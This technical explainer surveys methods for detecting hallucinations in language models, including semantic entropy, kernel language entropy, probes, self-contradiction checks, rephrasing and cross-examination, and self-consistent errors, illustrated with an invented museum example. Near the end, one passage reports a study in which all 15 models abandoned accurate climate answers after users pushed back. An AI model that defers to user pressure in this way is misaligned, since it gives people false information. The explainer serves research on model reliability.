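2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim might answer, without using the claim's own details.
3. The original model gives three new short answers to each question.
4. The program calculates the semantic entropy of the three answers and the original claim together.
5. The claim's score is the average over the six questions.

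Suppose the claim is that the Velden Museum opened in 1913. One question is "When did the museum open?", and the new answers are 1931, 1931 and 1926. With the original 1913, the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the entropy is 1.04. A badly aimed question, such as "What kind of place opened in Velden?", might get four matching answers and an entropy of 0. Averaging the two entropies would then give only 0.52. Farquhar and colleagues report that badly aimed questions were the main source of errors.

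"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested semantic entropy on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. The count-only version of semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than P(True) and than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also had the best accuracy on the remaining claims until about 20% had been rejected, after which P(True) was slightly ahead.

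This is a small test of one model, and the method takes a lot of computation. Checking each claim requires 18 new answers, or 2,700 for the whole set. The prompt for each answer also includes the biography up to that point, so an early false statement could influence all the later answers in the same way and make them agree.

### How grouping errors distort the score

Every step after the grouping assumes that the groups are right. In the Velden example, a single misplaced answer changes the entropy considerably:

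| Grouping | Group sizes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 |
| One of the 1931 answers in a group of its own | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 |
| The 1913 answer grouped with 1931 | 4, 1 | 0.50 |

Splitting answers that mean the same thing into separate groups causes false alarms, and merging answers with different meanings hides disagreement. In one false alarm from the *Nature* study, Llama 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service and correctly answered 1 October 1998, but one of the samples gave only the year. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. Entropy over wordings did not flag it, because the wordings were nearly identical. Whether the year alone counts as the same answer depends on what the user wanted to know, which an entailment model can't determine from two sentences.

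Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of their grouping decisions by hand and found 92.7% correct on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Each question needs several comparisons, so the chance of at least one error per question is higher than these rates suggest. For example, ten answers with the same meaning need nine comparisons with the first. If each comparison has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 37% chance that at least one answer is put in the wrong group.

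A looser rule reduces harmful splits but can make the score depend on the order of the answers. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues grouped two answers if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Under this rule, "the 1930s" matches both 1931 and 1934, which contradict each other. If "the 1930s" comes first among these three answers, both years join its group and the entropy is 0. If 1931 comes first, 1934 starts a second group and the entropy is 0.64.

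### Kernel language entropy: degrees of similarity

Nikitin and colleagues replace the groups with degrees of similarity. They point out that semantic entropy treats "apple" and "granny smith" as being just as different as "apple" and "house". Their method, kernel language entropy, puts the similarity of every pair of answers into a square table, or matrix, called a kernel. They scale the matrix so that its diagonal adds up to 1 and calculate the von Neumann entropy, a measure from quantum physics:

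KLE = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ

Here λ₁, λ₂, … are the eigenvalues of the matrix, which measure how much independent variation it contains. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If the answers have nothing in common, both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69. If they are identical, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0 and the entropy is 0. "In 1931" and "in the early 1930s" might have a similarity of 0.8, which gives an entropy of 0.33, whereas semantic entropy could only be 0 or 0.69.

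Semantic entropy is a special case of this formula. Nikitin and colleagues prove this by building a matrix in which answers from different groups have a similarity of 0. For the Velden answers, the block for 1931 would have three rows and three columns with 0.2 in every cell. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is 0.6, and the two remaining answers contribute eigenvalues of 0.2 each. These eigenvalues equal the shares from before, so the entropy is again 0.95.

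An entailment model compares each pair of answers in both directions to calculate their similarity. Entailment scores 1, a neutral result 0.5 and contradiction 0. A heat kernel, based on the equation for how heat flows, then spreads these scores through the whole set, so two answers become somewhat similar if both resemble a third.

Nikitin and colleagues tested the method on 60 combinations of model and dataset, and it beat the earlier methods in most of them. The next table shows their AUROC figures for the two largest models, averaged over the five datasets.

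| Method | Llama 2 70B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over wordings | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy did worse here than in the *Nature* study, and P(True) beat it on Llama 2 70B. One likely reason is that Nikitin and colleagues grouped answers with DeBERTa, a small entailment model, while Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5. If DeBERTa splits groups more often, methods with all-or-nothing groups, such as semantic entropy, would be affected most. The two studies also used different models to mark the answers, so the grouping tool may not explain the whole gap.

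An entailment model that handles genetics poorly might label the answers "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" as neutral. A measure that allows partial similarity would then count them as partly similar, which lowers the score even though one of them must be wrong.

### EigenScore: comparing answers inside the model

EigenScore avoids entailment models altogether. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, compare the hidden states that the language model computes while it generates each answer. A hidden state is a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. They take the one for the last token of each answer, from a layer halfway through the network, and calculate how strongly the states of K answers vary together. The result is a covariance matrix with K rows and columns. EigenScore is the average logarithm of its eigenvalues:

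EigenScore = (1/K) × Σ ln λᵢ

The method first adds 0.001 to each number on the diagonal of the covariance matrix of the answers' hidden states, so that no eigenvalue is 0. When the answers have similar meanings, their hidden states are nearly alike, most eigenvalues are close to 0, and the score is low. For two answers whose states each have a variance of 1, the score is about 0 if the states are unrelated and about −0.83 if their correlation is 0.9.

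With ten answers per question from LLaMA-7B, EigenScore reached an AUROC of 0.80 on CoQA and 0.82 on SQuAD, while a score based on shared words reached 0.75 on both. On TriviaQA, EigenScore reached 0.83 and the model's average token probability reached 0.84. Chen and colleagues note that TriviaQA answers are mostly one or two words long, which leaves little variation in phrasing to correct for.

EigenScore can be combined with a second technique, which limits the most extreme values in the hidden states during generation to make the model less likely to repeat a confident error. This raised EigenScore's AUROC by about 0.01. Neither works with commercial models that return only text, and EigenScore still needs all the extra answers.

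### Bayesian estimation: fewer samples

Generating ten extra answers per question takes too much compute for many uses, but the count-only formula works badly with fewer. With two samples, the entropy can only be 0 or 0.69, and with one it is always 0. Entropy also tends to come out too low in small samples because they miss the rarer meanings.

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, treat the true probabilities of the meanings as unknown. They start with a broad range of possibilities, narrow it with each sample, and take the average entropy over what remains. In a simple version, there are K possible meanings and every set of probabilities is equally plausible at first. After N samples, of which cⱼ have meaning j, the estimate is:

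E = h(K + N) − Σ [(cⱼ + 1) / (K + N)] × h(cⱼ + 1), where h(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n

If two samples both give 1931 and there are three possible meanings, the estimate is 0.78, while counting gives 0. The estimate is higher because two matching answers are only weak evidence of agreement. For the five Velden answers, the estimate is 0.93, close to the 0.95 from counting.

The full method adds two kinds of information. Since K is unknown, it uses the numbers of meanings found in a training set of 200 questions. It also uses the probability of each sampled answer as a minimum for the probability of its meaning, which is why it can work with one sample. If the model gave its only sampled answer a probability of 0.95, at most 0.05 remains for all other meanings, so the entropy must be low.

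Ciosek and colleagues tested three models on four datasets. Averaged over the 12 combinations, their method's AUROC was 0.75 with two samples, compared with 0.68 for counting, and 0.78 with five samples, compared with 0.76. The method can also keep sampling until its estimate is precise enough, which gives harder questions more samples. Used this way, it needed 59% as many samples as the *Nature* method to reach the same AUROC.

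### Semantic entropy probes: no extra samples

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoid the need to sample extra answers after training. They train a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's hidden state to predict whether a question has high or low semantic entropy. For each training question, they generate one answer and store a hidden state, then sample ten more answers to label the question's semantic entropy as high or low. After training, a new question needs only one answer. The probe can also use the hidden state from just before the answer begins, so a system could decline a question without generating anything.

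The probes predicted whether entropy was high or low with an AUROC between about 0.7 and 0.95. The highest figures, on BioASQ, may be misleading. That dataset has many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different meanings, so a probe could do well just by recognising these questions.

Another experiment is better evidence that the probes detect uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B passages containing the answers to TriviaQA questions. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had been trained without passages.

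On questions from a familiar dataset, the probes detected hallucinations about as well as probes trained directly on right and wrong answers. On unfamiliar datasets, their average AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher, depending on the model. They performed less well than semantic entropy itself, and even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss self-consistent errors.

### Probes for invented names and dates in long answers

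Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, train probes on factual errors instead of uncertainty. The probes target invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, and score each token as the model generates it. For training data, they had several open models write long, detailed answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity and labelled it as supported or not.

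They tried a linear probe, which leaves the language model unchanged, and a LoRA probe, which also trains small additions to the model's weights. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B on long factual answers (LongFact), long medical answers (HealthBench), trivia and mathematics problems.

| Detector | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
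| Next-token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

A version of semantic entropy adapted to long answers did no better on LongFact than the entropy of single tokens, which requires no extra samples. The comparison somewhat favours the probes because, on long answers, the same labelling process produced both their training data and the test labels. The probes could therefore learn the patterns in its labels, including its mistakes. When Obeso and colleagues inserted known errors into Wikipedia passages, the process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. But shared labelling can't explain the whole difference, because the probes also did better on MATH, where there are no entities to label and each solution gets a single score.

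Probes trained on one model also worked on text from other models, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower, so they cannot be relying entirely on the uncertainty of the model that generated the text. Probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on LongFact than those trained on long answers.

The best probe found 72% of the invented entities in LongFact while wrongly flagging 10% of the real ones. In an answer with 90 real entities and 10 invented ones, it would flag about seven invented entities and nine real ones. It may also miss false statements that connect real entities, such as one that credits a real botanist with founding the wrong museum. On a set of short factual questions, Obeso and colleagues tried stopping the model whenever a token's score passed a threshold. The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing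 about half of the correct answers.

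## Do a model's other statements contradict its answer?

In this section, hallucination means a false statement. Sampling one prompt many times won't expose a hallucination that appears in every answer, such as a founding date of 1913 for the Velden Museum. Another of the model's statements may still rule that date out, for example by giving the founder's birth year as 1905. Researchers have looked for such conflicts by eliciting a second sentence about the same fact, rephrasing the question, asking follow-up questions and comparing logically linked answers. These checks catch some errors that repeated sampling misses, but an answer can also change because the question was ambiguous or because the user objected.

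### Eliciting a second sentence about the same fact

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, start with a description that a model has written from memory. They go through it one sentence at a time:

1. A small program extracts a fact from the sentence in three parts, such as "He", "was born" and a date.
2. The model receives the preceding text and the first two parts, and writes a new sentence that supplies the third.
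3. A language-model judge explains whether the two sentences contradict each other, then answers yes or no.
4. If the answer is yes, the judge rewrites the original sentence without the conflicting detail.

ChatGPT wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman "was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States". Its second sentence gave his birth year as 1960. The judge deleted the date and kept the country. According to Wikipedia, Freeman was born in 1957, so both sentences were wrong. Both sentences were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, so deleting the detail is safer than choosing between the two versions.

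The blank in step 2 keeps the new sentence on the same fact but lets the model fill in a different answer. This largely avoids a problem with SelfCheckGPT, whose samples can omit the relevant fact.

Mündler and colleagues tested the method on 360 descriptions of 30 subjects. ChatGPT was the judge throughout the table below.

| Model that wrote the text | Sentences it contradicted | Contradictions that online text could not settle | Judge's precision | Judge's recall |
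|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.7% | 27.5% | 80.1% | 79.7% |
| ChatGPT | 17.7% | 35.2% | 84.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 19.0% | 30.1% | 72.9% | 89.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 22.9% | 20.5% | 74.4% | 83.2% |

The second column shows how often two versions of the same sentence contradicted each other. The second version appeared only during the check, so a user who read ChatGPT's descriptions would not have found a contradiction in every sixth sentence. Mündler and colleagues leave contradictions between different parts of a text to future work.

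The last two columns measure how well the judge recognised contradictory pairs. They don't show what share of all false sentences the method found, because a false sentence that the model repeats in step 2 produces no contradiction. On ChatGPT's text, recall was 82.1% with GPT-4 as the judge but only 25.1% with Vicuna.

Giving the model retrieved text made contradictions less common. On 1,500 short questions, the judge flagged contradictions in 18.2% of ChatGPT's answers without retrieved text and 12.7% with it. For Llama 2, the share fell from 38.0% to 21.5%. Many of the remaining contradictions arose when the retrieved text was irrelevant or lacked the answer. Checking a description used 79 times as many tokens as writing it and cost about four cents at the time.

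### Finding a contradiction inside a document

Finding a contradiction in a long document is much harder than judging whether two given sentences conflict, as Li, Raheja and Kumar (2023) showed with a test set called *CONTRADOC*. It has 449 documents that contradict themselves and 442 that don't, drawn from news, stories and Wikipedia. To make the contradictions, GPT-4 picked statements from a document and wrote conflicting versions, such as one in which a woman donates her kidney to a close friend instead of a stranger. A program added one of these to the document or substituted it for the original, and kept the result only if the text still read smoothly. Two people then checked that the document contradicted itself.

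GPT-4's results depended heavily on how much help the prompt gave:

| Task | Success on contradictory documents |
|---|---|
| Say whether the document contradicts itself | 8.0% |
| Say whether it does, and quote the evidence | 35.6% |
| Pick the five most suspicious sentences, knowing that there is a contradiction | 70.2% |
| Find the sentence that conflicts with a given one | 77.2% |

Asking GPT-4 for evidence in the second task raised its share of yes answers on the contradictory documents from 8% to 39%, and it usually quoted the right sentence when it answered yes. Its low score on the first task therefore partly reflects a bias toward answering no.

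On a sample of 150 documents, half of which contained contradictions, human readers located 26.7% of the contradictions, compared with 34.7% for GPT-4. Each document had only one reader, so the difference may be partly chance, but people miss most contradictions in unfamiliar text when nobody points them out.

GPT-4 found conflicting numbers (87.7%) and negations (85.1%) far more often than conflicting emotions (50.0%), such as a rescue team that searches "worriedly" in one place and "happily" in another. It located 89.0% of contradictions between sentences more than four apart but only 50.7% of those within a single sentence, the opposite of what Li and colleagues expected. They suspect this is because different kinds of contradiction tend to occur at different distances.

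Newer models flag documents as contradictory more often. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, using self-consistency decoding to combine several answers, flagged 78.7% of the contradictory documents and 29.7% of the consistent ones. If one document in ten contradicted itself, a checker with those rates would flag 79 contradictory documents and 267 consistent ones in every thousand, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct. A language model wrote the contradictions in CONTRADOC and a program inserted them, so real contradictions may differ.

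### What can faithfulness mean when the source disagrees with itself?

A document that dates the Velden Museum to 1931 on one page and 1934 on another both supports and contradicts each year. In formal logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, so this document would also support the claim that the museum stands beside a lake. Under the definition of faithfulness used for summaries, that claim is unsupported because neither page is evidence of a lake, but the definition doesn't determine which year a summary may give.

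A checker therefore needs a further rule. A lenient rule passes a claim if any passage supports it. Either year would pass, and so would a summary that gave 1931 in its first line and 1934 in its last. SummaC's basic method is in effect lenient, because it keeps only the highest score. A strict rule passes a claim only if some passage supports it and none contradicts it. Neither year would pass by itself, but "The document gives both 1931 and 1934" would, and so would a summary that left the year out.

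The strict rule seems better for most uses, because the reader of a summary that gives only one year has no reason to suspect a conflict. But it needs an exception for documents that correct themselves. If the second page says that 1934 was an error in an earlier edition, the document as a whole supports 1931, and a checker that reads one sentence at a time could easily miss this.

The problem becomes more common when a system retrieves several documents to answer one question, because their authors may disagree or have written at different times. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) tests whether language models can detect conflicts among the retrieved documents. It covers three types of contradiction and acknowledges that real collections may contain others, such as conflicts over numbers, dates or causes.

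### Rephrasing the question

When there is no source, a checker can ask a model for the same fact in different words. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues did this in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) with BERT and similar models, which fill in a missing word. They collected 328 phrasings of 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a product's maker. For the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, a version of BERT completed "was born in" with Amsterdam, which is correct, "is native to" with Madagascar, and "is a …-born person" with Luxembourg.

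The consistency score is the share of pairs of phrasings that produce the same answer. Four phrasings make six pairs, so if three produce "Amsterdam" and one produces "Madagascar", three of the six pairs match and the score is 50%. The models could choose only from a list of plausible answers, which made the task easier.

| Model | Correct on the standard phrasing | Same answer for a pair of phrasings | Correct on every phrasing |
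|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7% | 52.1% | 23.8% |
| Always the most common answer | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |

The last row is a rule that ignores the question's subject, for example by giving everyone the same birthplace. It is perfectly consistent but wrong more than three-quarters of the time. Among the real models, accuracy and consistency were correlated. BERT-large was 65.2% consistent on facts it got right with at least one phrasing, and 48.1% consistent on the others.

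Elazar and colleagues also trained a smaller BERT model to give matching answers to different phrasings. Its consistency on new relations rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and its accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. When they left out the ordinary language-model training done alongside it, consistency rose to 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%. Training a model only for consistency may therefore make its answers less accurate.

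These models are much smaller and older than current chatbots, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The experiment still shows why paraphrases are useful to a detector, since a wrong answer may depend on one wording.

### SAC3: varying the question and the model

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, used rephrased questions to detect hallucinations. Their main example is the question "Is 3691 a prime number?" GPT-3.5 answered no, saying that 7 and 13 divide it. It gave the same answer when the question was repeated, once with 7 and 19 as the divisors. But it correctly answered yes when asked "Is the number 3691 prime?" or when asked whether the number's only factors are 1 and itself.

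SAC3 has four steps:

1. A language model writes ten rephrasings of the question, and a second prompt removes any that have changed its meaning.
2. The original model answers each rephrased question.
3. A second model, called the verifier, answers the original question and the rephrasings.
4. A language-model judge compares each new question and answer with the original pair. A pair with the same meaning scores 0 and any other pair scores 1, and the average is the hallucination score.

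The judge has to see the questions because an answer's meaning can depend on them. "Is 3691 prime? No" is consistent with "Does 3691 have a factor besides 1 and itself? Yes", although the answers are opposites. If eight of the ten new pairs disagree with the original, the score from rephrasing is 0.8. The full method adds the verifier's scores, weighted by how much the developer trusts the verifier.

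The table shows AUROC for GPT-3.5's answers. The verifier is Guanaco, an open model with 33 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues did not report verifier results for the first two sets on this measure.

| Test set | Repeating the question | Rephrasing it | Verifier answers the rephrasings | Everything combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 0.659 | 0.994 | – | – |
| US senators | 0.561 | 0.997 | – | – |
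| HotpotQA | 0.742 | 0.813 | 0.880 | 0.870 |
| Natural Questions | 0.705 | 0.772 | 0.727 | 0.772 |

The scores above 0.99 overstate how well the method works. Every number in the first set is prime, so the correct answer is always yes, and the "hallucinated" answers, which Zhang and colleagues wrote themselves, are all no. A model that said yes to every rephrased question would get a perfect AUROC on this set even if it couldn't identify primes. The senator questions have the same weakness, because their correct answer is always no.

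The lower two rows are better evidence because, for each, people marked GPT-3.5's own answers to 250 questions as right or wrong. Rephrasing raised the AUROC by about 0.07 on both sets. The verifier helped on HotpotQA, where it did better than GPT-3.5, but on Natural Questions its answers were less useful than rephrasing alone. A second model only helps if it knows enough to answer and does not make the same mistakes as the first. On the senator questions, both verifiers that Zhang and colleagues tried often declined to answer, so they did poorly at finding the false claims.

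Most of the gain came from the first few rephrasings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that two to four are enough for a reasonable result with little computation.

### Follow-up questions

A rephrased question still asks for the same fact. A follow-up question asks for a different one that has to fit the first. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, use this idea in a form of cross-examination. One model makes a claim, and an examiner model questions it:

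1. The examiner receives the claim and writes questions about it.
2. The first model answers them.
3. The examiner can ask further questions based on those answers.
4. When it has no more questions, the examiner decides whether the answers fit the claim.

In an invented example, the claim is that the Velden Museum opened in 1913. When the examiner asks who founded the museum and when the founder was born, the model answers Ada Brandt and 1905. Brandt would have been eight when the museum opened, so at least one of the three statements is wrong. This conflict would appear even if the model repeated "1913" in every sample. But the conflict doesn't show which statement is wrong, so rejecting the original claim is a guess. Cohen and colleagues report that cross-examination outperformed the earlier methods they tested on four sets of factual questions.

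The examiner can also fail by generating the wrong questions. If its questions had covered only the museum's location and exhibits, the answers would probably have been consistent with either year.

Invented references suit this approach because every real publication has authors. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal et al., 2023) describes a test that asks a model several times, in separate conversations, who wrote a title it has suggested, and then compares the answers. For a real and well-known paper, the answers should contain the same names. For an invented title such as "The Ferns of Velden", one answer might be Brandt and Huber, and another Novak and Stein. Models often gave inconsistent authors for invented references and often recalled who wrote real ones.

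Asking a model to list a reference's authors reveals more than asking whether the reference exists. A model can easily answer yes every time, but several names are unlikely to match across answers by chance. The check is less reliable for obscure papers, because a model may have learned a real title without its authors. A model can also attach the same famous researcher to every invented paper in a field, which makes a false reference look consistent.

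### Combining answers by logic

A developer may want to repair conflicting answers as well as detect them. BeliefBank, a system that Kassner and colleagues described in 2021, stores a model's earlier answers in a memory along with rules that connect them. If the model has said that a swallow is a bird, that birds have wings and that a swallow has no wings, a solver finds the smallest change that makes the answers agree. Changing an answer counts as a larger change if the model gave it with more confidence.

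BeliefBank's rules have to come from people or an existing database. ConCoRD, a system from Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), instead uses an entailment model to judge which answers conflict. It considers several possible answers to each question and looks for the best combination. An invented example with two questions shows the principle:

| When did the museum open? | Did it exist during the First World War? | Compatible? | Combined probability |
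|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 (0.5) | No (0.8) | no | 0.40 |
| 1913 (0.5) | Yes (0.2) | yes | 0.10 |
| 1931 (0.4) | No (0.8) | yes | 0.32 |
| 1931 (0.4) | Yes (0.2) | no | 0.08 |

Taken separately, the most probable answers are "1913" and "no", which cannot both be true. The best compatible combination is "1931" and "no", so the system changes the opening year. (ConCoRD lowers the score of a conflicting combination instead of forbidding it, since the entailment model can be wrong.)

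The repair succeeds if the model's more confident answer is the correct one. If the museum really opened in 1913, the procedure has made the two answers consistent by replacing a true answer with a false one.

### A model's verdict on its own answer

The method from Mi and colleagues, LaaB, uses a logical link that exists for every question. After the model answers, a second prompt makes it judge whether that answer is correct. The verdict is another statement that may be false, and its truth depends on the truth of the answer:

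| Model's verdict | If the verdict is right | If the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, the answer is correct" | the answer is true | the answer is false |
| "No, the answer is incorrect" | the answer is false | the answer is true |

If a model is asked whether its answer is correct and says yes, the answer and the verdict are either both right or both wrong. If it says no, exactly one of them is right. This rule holds whatever the facts are, so it can't identify a false answer by itself. If the model answers "1913" and then confirms it, both statements may be wrong.

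Mi and colleagues also use the model's internal values. They train one classifier on these values to predict whether the answer is false and another to predict whether the verdict is false. If the model has said yes, the answer is false exactly when the verdict is false, so the two probabilities should be equal. Suppose the classifiers give 0.7 and 0.2. Training penalises the gap between them. If the model had said no, the probability that the answer is false should equal the probability that the verdict is true, here 0.8. After training, only the first classifier is needed, so a user doesn't have to wait for the verdict.

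The table gives average accuracy over four datasets. The third and fourth columns show results for the same classifier on the model's hidden states, trained without the rule in the third column and with it in the fourth.

| Model | Its own verdict | Hidden states | Hidden states with the rule | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.6% | 75.4% | 77.5% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.0% | 79.7% | 81.5% | 77.3% |
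| Qwen 2.5 32B | 74.9% | 78.2% | 80.2% | 76.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.4% | 74.9% | 75.8% | 69.2% |

The rule raised each model's accuracy by one to two percentage points, though on some datasets it made little difference or slightly lowered accuracy. The method needs labelled training answers and access to the model's internals, so it suits companies that run their own models. Forcing a yes or no also hides cases where the model would have answered "I don't know".

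### When a changed answer is not a contradiction

Two different answers contradict each other only if they cannot both be true. Elazar and colleagues point out that naming a city and then its country as someone's birthplace is not contradictory. Their consistency score also excludes relations with several correct answers. For example, a model asked which country borders Albania can correctly say Greece one time and Kosovo the next.

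Ambiguous wording is harder to rule out. "When did the museum open?" could refer to its founding ceremony or to the first day it admitted visitors. Rephrasing the question may favor a different meaning, so two different answers may both be correct. Even Elazar and colleagues' carefully checked phrasings are only approximate paraphrases, since a person can be native to a place without having been born there. That difference doesn't justify answering "Madagascar" for Pauw, but it could account for smaller discrepancies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rephrasing may help SAC3 partly because it makes an ambiguous question clearer. If so, some of SAC3's corrections come from a better question rather than from a conflict in what the model has learned.

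The date and place can affect a chatbot's answer as much as the wording of the question. For its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the responses to 22 questions by hand, on subjects from simple facts to voter identification and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, but in a handful of cases the chatbots were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer altogether.

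Full Fact also found that some chatbots gave outdated information as if it were current, so a later answer might differ because it was up to date. Several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. If a chatbot gives the English rule on Sunday and the Scottish rule on Monday without naming the nation, both answers are misleading, but each rule may be correct for its own nation. A checker should therefore specify the place and date before it counts a difference as a contradiction.

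A model may also contradict itself because a user pressures it. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) reports on research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which all 15 models abandoned accurate climate answers after users pushed back. The later answers contradicted the first ones, but the first ones were true, so a detector that treated the reversal as evidence against them would have been wrong.

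This is a reason to keep follow-up questions neutral. "When was the founder born?" can expose a conflict without suggesting an answer, while "Are you sure? I read that it opened in 1934" tests whether the model will defer to the user. Starting a new conversation for each question also helps, because the model's context won't include the user's objection or its own earlier answer.

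## What happens when a model repeats the same mistake?

If a model gives the same false answer every time, comparing its answers with each other cannot reveal the mistake. Larger models make fewer errors that vary between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, which appear in every sample. Checking with a second model exposes some of these self-consistent errors, and the second model's accuracy seems to matter more than whether it comes from a different model family.

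### Why sampling misses a repeated error

Suppose the Velden Museum opened in 1931, but a model answers 1913 in all ten samples. The semantic entropy is 0, just as it would be if all ten answers were 1931, because the calculation uses only the sizes of the groups of matching answers. For the same reason, nine answers of 1913 and one of 1931 get the same score as nine of 1931 and one of 1913. Any detector that relies only on how the answers vary can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one if they vary equally little.

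A model can give the same wrong answer in every sample even if it would sometimes answer differently. If it gives that answer with probability p and the samples are independent, the probability that ten samples all contain it is p¹⁰.

| Probability of the wrong answer | Fills all 10 samples | Fills all 50 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% |
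| 0.99 | 90% | 61% |

If a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.95, fifty samples would usually include at least one different answer. But different answers would appear just as often if the 0.95 answer were correct, so the extra samples only give a better estimate of the model's confidence.

The sampling temperature also affects which errors look consistent. Suppose an answer is a single token with only one possible alternative, and the model gives it a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, that probability rises to 0.988, and the chance that all 15 samples give that answer rises from 21% to 83%.

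### How common are self-consistent errors?

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated one greedy answer to each question and 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning, which they tested by entailment in both directions. They counted these errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, using trivia (TriviaQA) and science (SciQ) questions. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

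A larger model therefore makes fewer errors overall, but repeated sampling can expose a smaller share of them. The errors may also differ between model sizes. A larger model may correctly answer some questions that a smaller one consistently got wrong, but repeat the same wrong answer to others where the smaller model's answers varied.

The share of errors that repeat also depends on the model. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) used a looser definition, counting an error as repeated when none of three sampled answers was correct and at least two matched. One model, for example, said three times that Masahito Noto plays baseball, when the reference answer is football. Repeated errors made up between 59% and 77% of all hallucinations for three of the four models, but only 16% to 30% for the fourth, Dream. Dream and another of the models, LLaDA, got 347 of the same questions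 wrong. On 181 of these, LLaDA repeated a wrong answer while Dream's answers varied, and the reverse happened on only 17.

These models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined larger ones, using results from 53 participants in a graduate computing course. The participants drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, including questions from GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. In 77% of GPT-4.1's GPQA results, at least 80% of the answers agreed. The most common answer was right in 52% of these high-agreement results, compared with 48% of all its results, so strong agreement was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. Agreement was more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, which was right in 64% of its high-agreement results and 52% of all its results.

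In a smaller check on 48 of the questions, with ten samples each, Ding found a similar pattern in Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on only 20% of the questions where it reached 80% agreement. This is a weaker condition than the unanimity Tan and colleagues required. All of these models now have successors.

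Multiple-choice questions may also exaggerate the problem, because some of the agreement between samples comes from an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options, the content of GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same across orders for only 56% of questions. Shuffling could therefore expose some errors that repeated sampling misses. A few of the questions also seem ambiguous or have the wrong reference answer, so a model that consistently answers correctly can be marked wrong every time.

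*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports a related pattern. Models that applied medical concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to a set of known mistakes, after controlling for their scores on medical knowledge tests. The pattern held across models, but within one model, consistency on a concept did not predict whether the model would make mistakes about it.

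### How much do other detectors lose?

Tan and colleagues tested each detector on self-consistent errors mixed with correct answers, then on the same number of other errors mixed with correct answers. They trained the probe on the model's hidden states for correct and incorrect answers from the same dataset. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Detector | SciQ, self-consistent errors | SciQ, other errors | TriviaQA, self-consistent errors | TriviaQA, other errors |
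|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Average token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
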